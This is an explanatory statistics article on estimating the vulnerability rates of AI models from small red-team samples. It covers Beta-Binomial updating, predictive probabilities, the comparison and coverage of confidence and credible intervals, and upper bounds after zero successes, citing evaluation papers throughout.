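# Beta-Binomial Bayesian estimation of model vulnerability rates from small red-team samples

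## The quantity being estimated and the Beta-Binomial update

Red teaming means attacking an AI model to find inputs that make it misbehave. The attacker may be a person or another program, and the misbehaviour may be anything from writing instructions for a phishing site to leaking confidential email while acting as an agent. Often the team wants only one working attack, since it proves that a weakness exists and the developer can look for a fix. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and distinguishes it from measurement, where the team counts how often an attack works and reports a rate.

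A rate estimated from a small count is imprecise. An attack that works 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing every attempt in a ten-attempt test. The Beta-Binomial model represents this uncertainty by turning the count into a probability distribution over the true rate. The model is Bayesian, so the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the rate, chosen before counting any attempts. Combining the prior with the counts gives a second distribution, the posterior.

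### What one attempt measures

An attempt is one run of an attack against the model, and it either succeeds or fails. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an attempt into three steps: an attacker rewrites a harmful request as an adversarial prompt, the model responds, and a judge scores the response 1 for harmful or 0 for not harmful. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for certain phrases, or another language model.

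The attack success rate (ASR) is the observed share of successes, counted over either attempts or attack goals, which are the harmful requests that the attacker wants answered. The two rates can differ when the team tries a request more than once. ASR@N is the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

The number of attempts per request can greatly change an attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, with ASRs of 0.89 and 0.31. Both figures were shares of harmful requests, but the experimenters had generated 392 responses to each request for the first attack and kept the most promising one, while for the second they had generated a single response. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts will produce at least one success about 98% of the time. The first attack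 may still be better, but we can't tell from these figures.

The team wants to estimate the vulnerability rate θ, the unknown probability that one attempt succeeds. If k of n attempts succeed, the ASR over attempts is k/n, which is an estimate of θ.

θ is a property of the model, attack, prompt set, sampling settings and judge together, not of the model alone. The prompt set matters because it may include requests that are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a well-known evaluation and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. For some categories in that set, requests with no attack had success rates of 80 to 94%. A high θ on prompts like these is very weak evidence of danger.

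Sampling settings can change the chance of success on individual prompts while barely changing the average. The same researchers took 100 harmful prompts and drew 49 responses to each under each of 49 settings, which varied in temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) and other ways. The average chance of success on a single attempt, which is θ for the whole set, stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But the chance fell for many prompts and rose from practically zero for others, so the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

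θ also depends on the judge. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, point out that if the judge is random and may label the same response differently on different occasions, θ describes the entire evaluation pipeline rather than the tested system alone. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, recommends treating all claims about prompt security as "configured measurements". On this view, the claim that "model X has a vulnerability rate of 10%" cannot be checked unless it specifies the attack, the prompts, the settings and the judge.

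### Why the counts are small

Automated attacks on a chatbot can run to thousands of attempts, and the choice of statistical method hardly matters for samples that large. Many red-team samples are much smaller. An agent that browses the web or works through a long task may need many steps per attempt, which Kher and colleagues give as a reason to limit repeated runs. Their own agent experiments covered 15 household tasks in a simulated home and 27 web-search questions, with repeated runs of each. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, name limited computing power as another cause of small samples.

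The need for expert time also keeps samples small. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) observes that evaluations of advanced or specialised abilities often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task, because good examples are expensive. One set of 510 contracts, annotated by law students and reviewed by attorneys, cost an estimated $2 million. That set tests contract reading rather than attacks, but a red team that pays a virologist or a security engineer by the hour has the same problem.

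A large test can still provide only a small sample for each type of attack. The 160 prompts with the dating-app question were divided into 16 categories of ten, so only ten prompts are available to estimate the rate for a single category. Pooling them with the other 150 would estimate the rate across all categories instead.

### From the count to the posterior

The model assumes that every attempt has the same probability of success, θ. It also assumes that the attempts are independent given θ, so once θ is known, the result of one attempt carries no information about the next.

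Real red teaming can violate the assumptions that θ is constant and that attempts are independent. A skilled human attacker learns from each refusal, so attempt 20 is a better attack than attempt 1 and θ rises during the test. A provider may also update the model partway through. Repeated attempts on the same prompt, or on close paraphrases of it, tend to succeed or fail together. The assumptions are safest when the team fixes the attack in advance and draws a fresh prompt at random for each attempt; θ is then the average success probability over the prompt set.

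Under these assumptions, any particular sequence of k successes and n − k failures has probability $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. Multiplying by the number of orders in which the successes could have come gives the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(k \mid \theta) = \binom{n}{k}\,\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}.$$

Once the team knows k, it can read this formula as a function of θ, called the likelihood. Suppose one of ten attempts succeeded. The probability of that result is 0.39 if θ is 10%, 0.12 if θ is 30%, and 0.01 if θ is 50%. A rate of 50% therefore fits the data poorly, but a rate of 30% is quite possible.

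For the prior, the model uses a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, set its shape:

$$p(\theta) = \frac{\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}, \qquad B(a,b) = \int_0^1 t^{a-1}(1-t)^{b-1}\,dt.$$

The denominator is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. When $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers, it equals $(a-1)!\,(b-1)!/(a+b-1)!$. The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a+b), so when $a$ is large relative to $b$, most of the probability is on high rates. Beta(1, 1) is flat, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible.

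The update takes three steps. Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

$$p(\theta \mid k) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\,\Pr(k \mid \theta).$$

Next, put in both formulas and drop every factor that doesn't contain θ, since such factors change only the height of the curve and not its shape:

$$p(\theta \mid k) \;\propto\; \theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}\cdot\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}.$$

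Finally, add the exponents:

$$p(\theta \mid k) \;\propto\; \theta^{(a+k)-1}(1-\theta)^{(b+n-k)-1}.$$

This again has the shape of a Beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. Its total probability must be 1, which fixes the missing constant, so the posterior is exactly **Beta(a + k, b + n − k)**. The analyst adds the number of successes to a and the number of failures to b. A prior that leads to a posterior of the same family is called a conjugate prior, and conjugacy lets the analyst compute this posterior with a spreadsheet formula, without simulation.

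The mean of the posterior is (a + k)/(a + b + n). A little rearrangement splits it into two parts:

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n} \;=\; \frac{a+b}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b} \;+\; \frac{n}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n}.$$

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate k/n, with weights proportional to a + b and n respectively. The sum a + b, called the prior sample size, acts like a number of attempts the analyst has already seen.

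*The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a chapter of the online textbook *Bayes Rules*, uses an election example to show how the prior and the data are weighted. A campaign manager summarises 30 old polls as a Beta(45, 55) prior on a candidate's support, with mean 45%. A new poll finds 30 supporters among 50 voters, or 60%. The posterior is Beta(75, 75), with mean 50%. The prior has the weight of 100 voters and the poll has the weight of 50, so the posterior mean is a third of the way from 45% to 60%.

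### One success in five, then five failures

In a hypothetical example, a red team starts from the flat Beta(1, 1) prior and makes five attempts, one of which succeeds. The posterior is Beta(1 + 1, 1 + 4) = Beta(2, 5). The team then makes five more attempts, and all of them fail. Using Beta(2, 5) as the new prior and adding five failures gives Beta(2, 10).

| Stage | Distribution of θ | Mean | Standard deviation |
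|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attempts | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 29 points |
| After 1 success in 5 | Beta(2, 5) | 29% | 16 points |
| After 1 success in 10 | Beta(2, 10) | 17% | 10 points |

A colleague who saw only the final tally of one success in ten would update Beta(1, 1) directly to Beta(1 + 1, 1 + 9), which is also Beta(2, 10). Bayes Rules' *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses* proves in general that updating in stages, in any order, gives the same posterior as updating once on all the data.

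The final mean of 17% is well above the observed 10% because the flat prior, which has a mean of 50%, counts as two attempts alongside the ten real ones. A different prior would raise the mean by a different amount, or lower it. The Beta(2, 10) curve peaks at exactly 10%, but its long right tail pulls the mean up. The tail is long because a rate of 25% or 30% could easily have produced one success in ten.

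### Predicting the next attempts

A deployer may care less about θ than about future attacks, for example how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in ten more attempts under the same conditions.

If θ were known, the binomial formula would answer this directly. Since it isn't, the analyst computes the answer for every possible θ and averages, weighting each by its posterior probability. Write the posterior as Beta(A, B) and let m be the number of successes in N future attempts. Then

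$$\Pr(m \mid \text{data}) = \int_0^1 \binom{N}{m}\theta^{m}(1-\theta)^{N-m}\,\frac{\theta^{A-1}(1-\theta)^{B-1}}{B(A,B)}\,d\theta .$$

Collecting the powers of θ and of 1 − θ leaves the integral that defines the Beta function, so

$$\Pr(m \mid \text{data}) = \binom{N}{m}\frac{B(A+m,\;B+N-m)}{B(A,B)} .$$

This is the Beta-Binomial distribution, after which the model is named. Analysts call it the predictive distribution here because it describes future results.

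With Beta(2, 10) and N = 10, the probability of no successes is B(2, 20)/B(2, 10) = 110/420, or about 26%, so the probability of at least one success is about 74%. Putting the raw rate of 10% into the binomial formula instead gives $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

The extra nine points are the net result of two opposing effects. The flat prior raises the mean of θ from 10% to 17%, and a fixed rate of one in six would give $1 - (5/6)^{10}$, about 84%. Averaging over θ to account for uncertainty then lowers this to 74%.

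To see why averaging lowers the figure, suppose θ is equally likely to be 5% or 30%. The probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 40% at the low rate and 97% at the high rate, which averages to 69%. At a fixed rate of 17.5%, halfway between the two, it is 85%. Raising the rate from 17.5% to 30% adds only 12 percentage points, because the probability is already close to 100%, while lowering it to 5% removes 45.

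The same effect appears when the analyst takes the ten attempts one at a time. The first fails with probability 10/12. A failure moves the posterior to Beta(2, 11), so the second fails with probability 11/13, the third with 12/14, and so on up to 19/21 for the tenth. Each failure is further evidence for a low θ, which makes the next failure more likely. Most factors cancel in the product of the ten fractions, leaving (10 × 11)/(20 × 21) = 110/420. A calculation with a fixed rate of one in six uses 10/12 all ten times, so it underestimates the probability of a long run of failures.

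The two effects can almost cancel out. With a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the same ten attempts give a predictive probability of 65%, almost identical to the raw calculation. The methods still differ because the raw calculation treats the 10% rate as certain. Under Beta(2, 10), the probability of three or more successes in the next ten attempts is about 26%, compared with 7% when θ is fixed at 10%.

Feng and colleagues use the same formula for a different purpose. In their model, the Beta distribution describes how θ varies from one harmful request to another, and they fit its two parameters to the counts for many requests. A result of 74% would mean that an attacker with ten attempts per request should expect to succeed on 74% of the requests, which is ASR@10. In the worked example, 74% is the probability of one event, given what the team knows about a single θ. A report that doesn't state which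 meaning applies will mislead some readers.

### Intervals and coverage

A credible interval summarizes the posterior as a range that contains θ with a stated probability. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end of Beta(2, 10) leaves a 95% credible interval from 2.3% to 41%. Given the statistical model and the prior, there is a 95% probability that θ lies in that range. The interval is wide because there were only ten attempts.

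A confidence interval comes from frequentist statistics, which treats θ as a fixed unknown number with no probability distribution. The 95% describes the procedure. If the team repeated its entire test many times under the same conditions and computed a new interval each time, 95% of those intervals should contain the true θ. The 95% is not the probability that the team's actual interval contains θ, since that interval either contains it or doesn't. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread confidence intervals as credible intervals.

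Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the true θ. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but many procedures rest on approximations that fail in small samples. If a 95% interval contains θ in only 85% of samples, it is too narrow or in the wrong place, and its users are more confident than they should be.

Statisticians estimate coverage by simulation because the true θ is unknown in a real red-team test. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 values of θ at random and generated 200 artificial datasets from each value at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100), for 80,000 datasets in all. They computed intervals from every dataset and counted how many contained the θ that generated the data. They also tested credible intervals, although these don't guarantee any particular coverage over repeated samples. The result is an average over many values of θ, so an interval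 with good average coverage can still have poor coverage at particular rates, including the very low ones that a developer hopes to find.

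## Two successes in 20 attempts: credible and confidence intervals compared

Suppose a red team makes 20 independent attempts and two succeed. The ASR over attempts is 10%, and the team wants a 95% interval for θ. Five common methods give the following intervals.

| Method | Kind of interval | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | Confidence | −3.1% to 23.1% | 26 points |
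| Wilson | Confidence | 2.8% to 30.1% | 27 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | Confidence | 1.2% to 31.7% | 30 points |
| Beta(1, 1) prior | Credible | 3.0% to 30.4% | 27 points |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior | Credible | 2.1% to 28.4% | 26 points |

Four of the five intervals for θ run from a few percent to about 30%. The normal approximation has a negative lower limit, which is impossible for a rate, and its upper limit is five to nine percentage points below the others.

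### The normal approximation

The usual textbook method relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results has roughly a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The observed rate $\hat\theta = k/n$ is an average of ones and zeros, so the theorem applies when n is large. The standard error measures how far $\hat\theta$ typically falls from θ, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within z = 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. This gives the interval

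$$\hat\theta \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}}.$$

For two successes in 20, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/20}$, or 6.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 13.1 points, and subtracting that from 10% gives a negative number.

According to Bowyer and colleagues, the lower limit is negative whenever $\hat\theta$ is above zero but below $1/(1+n/z^2)$. With 20 attempts this threshold is 16%, so one, two or three successes all produce a negative limit. It follows that in any test of 14 or more attempts, one to three successes give a negative lower limit and four or more never do. For example, three successes in 1,000 attempts give an interval of −0.04% to 0.64%.

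If no attempts succeed, the formula gives a standard error of zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, as if 20 failures had proved that the attack can never work. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in real results from a 20-question test of tool use, in which models had to spell out strings of letters with 26 tools, one per letter.

An analyst could cut off the negative part and report 0% to 23.1%, but the upper limit would still be too low. At a true rate of 25%, two or fewer successes would occur in about 9% of tests, so the data hardly rule that rate out. The normal interval excludes 25% because its formula uses the standard error for a rate of 10%, which is 6.7 points, while the standard error for a rate of 25% is 9.7 points.

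### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, fixes this by computing the standard error separately for each candidate value of θ. It keeps every θ that satisfies

$$|\hat\theta-\theta| \le z\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}.$$

Take θ = 30%. The standard error at that rate is 10.2 points, so the observed 10% is 1.95 standard errors away and 30% just stays in. Squaring both sides turns the condition into a quadratic in θ, whose two solutions are the limits:

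$$\frac{k+z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

For two successes in 20 attempts, the first term is 3.92/23.84, or 16.4%, and the second is 13.7 points. The limits are 2.8% and 30.1%. The limits always stay within the range from 0 to 1, and the interval has a positive width even with no successes.

The centre is well above 10% because $z^2$ is about 4, so the first term is close to (k + 2)/(n + 4), the rate the team would have observed with two extra successes and two extra failures. The Agresti-Coull interval adds these four extra results to the data and then applies the normal formula. Here it gives 1.8% to 31.6%, which is slightly wider than the Wilson interval but easy to compute by hand.

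Some jailbreak researchers already report Wilson intervals. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports them for attack success rates over 5,000 runs (1,000 prompts with five random seeds each), on the grounds that they remain valid when a defence or an attack is nearly perfect.

### Clopper-Pearson and its link to the Beta distribution

Wilson's method still uses a normal curve to approximate the distribution of the count. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities themselves. Writing X for the number of successes in n attempts and α for 5%, its limits solve

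$$\Pr(X\ge k\mid\theta_L)=\frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \Pr(X\le k\mid\theta_U)=\frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

The interval runs from θ = 1.2%, where the probability of two or more successes in 20 attempts is 2.5%, to θ = 31.7%, where the probability of two or fewer is 2.5%.

Statisticians call this interval exact. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) explains that the word means coverage is guaranteed at every sample size, not only for very large samples. The guarantee follows from how the limits are chosen. The lower limit exceeds the true θ only when the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed is below 2.5%, which happens in less than 2.5% of tests. The same argument applies to the upper limit, so the interval misses θ at most 5% of the time.

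The limits are also quantiles of Beta distributions, where the q quantile is the value with probability q below it. To see why, picture each attempt as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and succeeding if the number is below θ. At least k attempts succeed exactly when the k-th smallest number is below θ. For the k-th smallest number to fall at t, k − 1 of the others must be below t and n − k above it, so its density is proportional to $t^{k-1}(1-t)^{n-k}$. This is the Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, and therefore

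$$\Pr(X\ge k\mid\theta)=\Pr\big(\mathrm{Beta}(k,\,n-k+1)\le\theta\big).$$

The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1). The upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k), which follows from the same identity because "k or fewer" is the opposite of "k + 1 or more". With no successes the lower limit is 0, and with no failures the upper limit is 1.

For two successes in 20 attempts, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit comes from Beta(2, 19) and the upper limit from Beta(3, 18). A flat prior gives a Beta(3, 19) posterior, and the credible interval takes both limits from it. This interval is narrower because the posterior has one more success than Beta(2, 19), which raises the lower limit from 1.2% to 3.0%, and one more failure than Beta(3, 18), which reduces the upper limit from 31.7% to 30.4%. In Bayesian terms, Clopper-Pearson adds an imaginary failure to the data for the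 lower limit and an imaginary success for the upper limit, while the flat prior adds both for each limit.

Each Clopper-Pearson limit drops only half of the uniform prior, so Bowyer and colleagues are close when they describe the interval as the Bayesian one with that prior removed. The same comparison shows that any Beta(a, b) prior with a and b between 0 and 1 gives an equal-tailed interval inside the Clopper-Pearson interval.

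### The Bayesian intervals

The Jeffreys interval uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which has the weight of one attempt and puts more density near 0 and 1 than in the middle. After k successes in n attempts, the posterior is Beta(k + 0.5, n − k + 0.5), and the interval's limits are its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) tabulates these limits for seven to 30 attempts and gives 2.1% to 28.4% for two successes in 20.

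Brown and colleagues also give a frequentist reason to use the Jeffreys interval. Clopper-Pearson counts the whole probability of the observed result in each tail, which makes its interval too wide. The mid-P method, a common correction, counts only half. The Jeffreys limits are very close to the mid-P limits over most of the range, so an analyst who rejects priors can still use the Jeffreys interval.

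Both credible intervals in the table are equal-tailed, so each leaves 2.5% of the posterior probability on either side. A 95% highest-density interval instead contains the values of θ with the highest posterior density that together hold 95% of the probability. For Beta(3, 19) it runs from 1.8% to 27.7%, about 1.4 percentage points narrower than the equal-tailed interval. It leaves out 0.6% of the probability at the low end and 4.4% at the high end.

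This is an awkward trade-off for a red team, since the high rates are the dangerous ones. Equal-tailed intervals are also easier to convert to other quantities. The probability of at least one success in ten attempts is $1-(1-\theta)^{10}$, which always rises with θ, so converting the endpoints 3.0% and 30.4% gives the equal-tailed interval for that probability, about 27% to 97%. Converting the endpoints of a highest-density interval doesn't generally give another highest-density interval. Brown and colleagues found that the highest-density version of the Jeffreys interval was harder to compute and had worse coverage.

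A developer who only needs to know how high θ could be may prefer a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% above the limit. Under the flat prior, θ is below 27.1% with 95% probability. The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is 28.3%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a 97.5% bound, so a report that gives only an upper limit, such as 30.4%, should state whether it is a 95% or a 97.5% bound.

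An interval can have good two-sided coverage even when its individual limits are poor, because too many errors at one end can be offset by too few at the other. Brown and colleagues note that the Wilson interval has this flaw and the equal-tailed Jeffreys interval largely avoids it. With θ at 5% and 20 attempts, for example, the lower Wilson limit is above θ in 7.5% of tests instead of the intended 2.5%, while the upper limit is never below θ. The Wilson upper limit is therefore cautious here, but the lower limit is not safe to quote as proof that a model's rate exceeds some threshold.

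### Coverage at a fixed vulnerability rate

For any θ, an analyst can compute coverage without simulation by listing the counts whose intervals contain θ and adding up their binomial probabilities. If θ is 10%, the normal interval contains it when the team sees one to six successes in 20 attempts. Those counts have a total probability of 88%, which is the coverage. The same calculation for other rates and methods gives this table.

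| True θ | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta(1, 1) | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 98% | 98% | 82% | 98% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| 10% | 88% | 96% | 99% | 96% | 96% |
| 20% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 96% | 96% |

The normal interval performs worst at the low rates a developer hopes to find, mostly because it shrinks to the single point zero whenever no attempt succeeds. At θ = 1%, that happens in 82% of 20-attempt tests.

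The flat-prior interval also does badly when θ is 1%, but for a different reason. A single success raises its lower limit to 1.2%, so it misses θ in every test with a success. These misses make the model look more vulnerable than it is. Nearly all of the normal interval's misses at 1% make the model look safer, which is a worse mistake for a safety test.

The table shows only four rates, and coverage can change sharply between them. Counts are whole numbers, so coverage jumps when a tiny change in θ moves it into or out of the interval for one of them. Wilson coverage is 98% at θ = 1% but only 84% at 0.88%, just below the lower limit for one success in 20. Brown and colleagues found such dips near 0 and 1 for both the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, and proposed removing them by changing the limits at very low and very high counts.

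They found that the normal interval's coverage also changes abruptly, even in large samples. With 100 attempts, coverage is 95.2% at θ = 10.6% and 91.1% at θ = 10.7%. When θ is 0.5%, coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 attempts, then falls to 79.2% at 592. It falls because the interval for one success now ends just below 0.5%, and about 15% of tests have exactly one success.

Brown and colleagues also checked the advice in 11 popular textbooks, which typically allow the normal interval when nθ and n(1 − θ) are both at least 5 or 10. The analyst can't check this condition because θ is unknown, and meeting it doesn't ensure good coverage. With 40 attempts and θ at 50%, both products are 20, but a 95% normal interval covers θ only 91.9% of the time. Brown and colleagues recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer, and Agresti-Coull for larger ones because it is the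 simplest of the three.

### Average coverage in simulated evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage averaged over many rates θ, drawn from a uniform distribution, using the 80,000 simulated datasets described earlier. Each dataset holds N = 3, 10, 30 or 100 results. They tested 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%. Across five repeats with new random seeds, the results had standard errors of about 0.1 percentage points or less.

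For independent results, the Bayesian interval with a flat prior and the Wilson interval had close to the stated coverage at every sample size. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Coverage was too low for the normal interval and for the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results and takes an interval from the resampled averages. Even at N = 100, 95% normal intervals contained θ only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should.

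Much of that shortfall comes from the collapsed intervals. When θ is uniform, every count from 0 to N is equally likely. At N = 100, two of the 101 possible counts (0 and 100) give an interval of zero width, which always misses θ. The intervals for the other 99 counts must therefore cover θ about 94.4% of the time on average. At N = 3, the interval collapses for two of the four possible counts, so the normal interval misses at least half the time.

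The Bayesian interval was bound to do well in this experiment because the simulated θ came from the same uniform distribution that the analysis used as its prior. For every dataset, the posterior then gives θ a 95% chance of being in the interval, so the average coverage must be 95%, apart from simulation noise. The result confirms the calculation but can't show that a flat prior suits real models. Wilson's result is more informative because the method uses no prior, though it is still an average over all rates. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of θ, and the flat prior's intervals were then often too wide in small samples.

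The second experiment grouped the questions into clusters, such as several questions about the same passage. Each simulated cluster had its own success probability, which varied around an overall θ. Methods that treated the questions as independent, including Wilson and Clopper-Pearson, had poor coverage in small samples. A clustered standard error, which adjusts the normal interval for correlation within groups, didn't fix the problem. Only a Bayesian model with a separate rate for each cluster reached the right coverage at all sample sizes. Here too, the simulation and the analysis used the same priors for θ and for how much the clusters differed.

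They then compared two models. When each model had its own independent results, normal intervals for the difference in rates had coverage far below target in small samples. Bayesian intervals performed well for both the difference and the odds ratio, which divides one model's odds of success by the other's. Fisher's exact test, a standard method that guarantees coverage for the odds ratio, gave very wide intervals: 43.5% were infinitely wide at N = 3, and 1.9% still were at N = 100.

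In another experiment, both models answered the same questions, and their results were usually positively correlated. All the non-Bayesian methods again fell well short in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that includes this correlation, with separate posteriors for the two models as a simpler alternative.

### The disagreement over which method to use

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends reporting a standard error beside every language-model evaluation score and using the normal approximation for a 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. He says related questions need clustered standard errors and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases.

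The disagreement with Bowyer and colleagues is partly about sample size. Miller requires "a large number of questions" and suggests, based on one calculation, that new evaluations should have at least 1,000, enough to detect a three-point difference between two models in a typical case. With 100 successes in 1,000 attempts, the normal interval is 8.1% to 11.9% and the Wilson interval is 8.3% to 12.0%, so the choice hardly matters. But Miller also illustrates the method with a coding test of only 164 questions. Even a large sample isn't enough when successes are rare. With three successes in 1,000, the Wilson interval is 0.1% to 0.9%, while the normal interval has an upper limit of 0.64%.

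Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals work for evaluations with thousands of questions. They don't name a sample size at which the approximation becomes safe, because it depends on the context and is hard to determine in advance. They see little reason to risk using normal intervals, since Wilson and Bayesian intervals do no worse in large samples and take only a few lines of code. This argument is hard to refute for a red team with 20 attempts.

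Another approach to small samples, proposed in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), is to add one or two imaginary successes and the same number of failures to the data before bootstrap resampling. This is the same adjustment that Agresti-Coull makes, and it prevents the interval from shrinking to a single point when every result is the same.

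Others want guaranteed coverage. *CORE-RL* (2026), which estimates how often a trained control policy fails, uses Clopper-Pearson because very large samples are often impractical in safety certification and its coverage guarantee holds for any sample size and failure rate. Some statisticians made a similar case in published comments on the article by Brown and colleagues. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that covering too often is a smaller fault than covering too rarely. They also pointed out that newer exact methods keep the guarantee with shorter intervals than Clopper-Pearson.

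Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a 95% interval should aim for coverage close to 95% instead of at least 95%. They had called Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative", and they estimated that even the newer exact intervals could be 8% to 10% wider on average than Jeffreys or Wilson intervals. For two successes in 20, Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage with an interval about three percentage points wider than Wilson's. The extra width is a small drawback if someone will use the upper limit to decide whether to release a model.

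However, the guarantee depends on independent attempts with a constant θ. *CORE-RL* meets this condition by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for every run. If a red team instead tries ten variations of one prompt, the condition is violated, and none of these five intervals corrects for that.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) raises a different objection to Clopper-Pearson, after using it to bound the probability that a model produces harmful output. At one temperature setting the sample contained no harmful outputs, so the lower bound was zero. At another it contained four, and the bounds jumped as sampling continued. Credible intervals can jump too. If the twentieth attempt is the second success, the upper limit under a flat prior rises from about 25% to 30%, because one success is a large share of the evidence in such a small sample.

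## No successes in 20, 100 or 520 attempts: what a clean result shows

Suppose a red team makes 20 independent attempts and none succeeds. The ASR over attempts is 0%, but θ may well be higher. If θ were 5%, the team would still get a clean result about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). A clean result makes high vulnerability rates implausible but does not rule out low ones, so the most useful figure to report with it is an upper bound on θ.

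### The upper bound on θ

Each attempt fails with probability 1 − θ, so n independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-\theta)^n$. The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is the rate at which this probability equals 5%:

$$(1-\theta_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_U = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 20 attempts the bound is 13.9%. A model with any higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time.

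Under the flat Beta(1, 1) prior, the posterior after n failures is Beta(1, n + 1), with density $(n+1)(1-\theta)^n$. Integrating this from x to 1 gives the probability that θ is above x:

$$\Pr(\theta > x \mid \text{0 of } n) = (1-x)^{n+1}.$$

Setting the result to 5% gives an upper bound of $1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}$, which is 13.3% for 20 attempts. This bound equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for a test with one more failed attempt.

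| Clean attempts | Clopper-Pearson, $1-0.05^{1/n}$ | Beta(1, 1) prior, $1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}$ | Approximation, 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 2.92% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.573% | 0.577% |

By 100 attempts, the choice between these three formulas hardly matters. The choice of prior can matter much more. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) found in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that common "noninformative" priors give very different bounds when there are no successes.

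A one-sided bound suits a clean result better than a two-sided interval. After 20 failed attempts, the equal-tailed 95% credible interval runs from 0.12% to 16.1%, which excludes zero, the rate that best fits the data. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval includes zero, but its upper limit is 16.8%, compared with 13.9% for the one-sided bound.

In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested whether a fault detector would wrongly flag any of 20 fault-free components of a simulated system. It flagged none, and they reported an upper bound of 13.9% under the heading "Safety is an upper bound, not a zero count". The detector passed because this bound was below the 20% tolerance they had set in advance. The full experiment ran 3,456,000 simulated episodes, but they used 20 as the sample size because episodes from the same component are not independent. Dividing 3 by the number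 of episodes would have given an unjustified bound of about one in a million.

### The rule of three

Statisticians call the approximation 3/n the rule of three. Winkler and colleagues credit it to T. A. Louis in 1981 and to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, whose 1983 article in a medical journal had the title "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" The derivation takes logarithms of both sides of $(1-\theta_U)^n = 0.05$:

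$$n\ln(1-\theta_U) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, which leaves $\theta_U \approx 3/n$.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand imagined a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first report on the new one described no such reactions among 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's risk. Even if the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients. The report is therefore almost no evidence that the new agent is safer.

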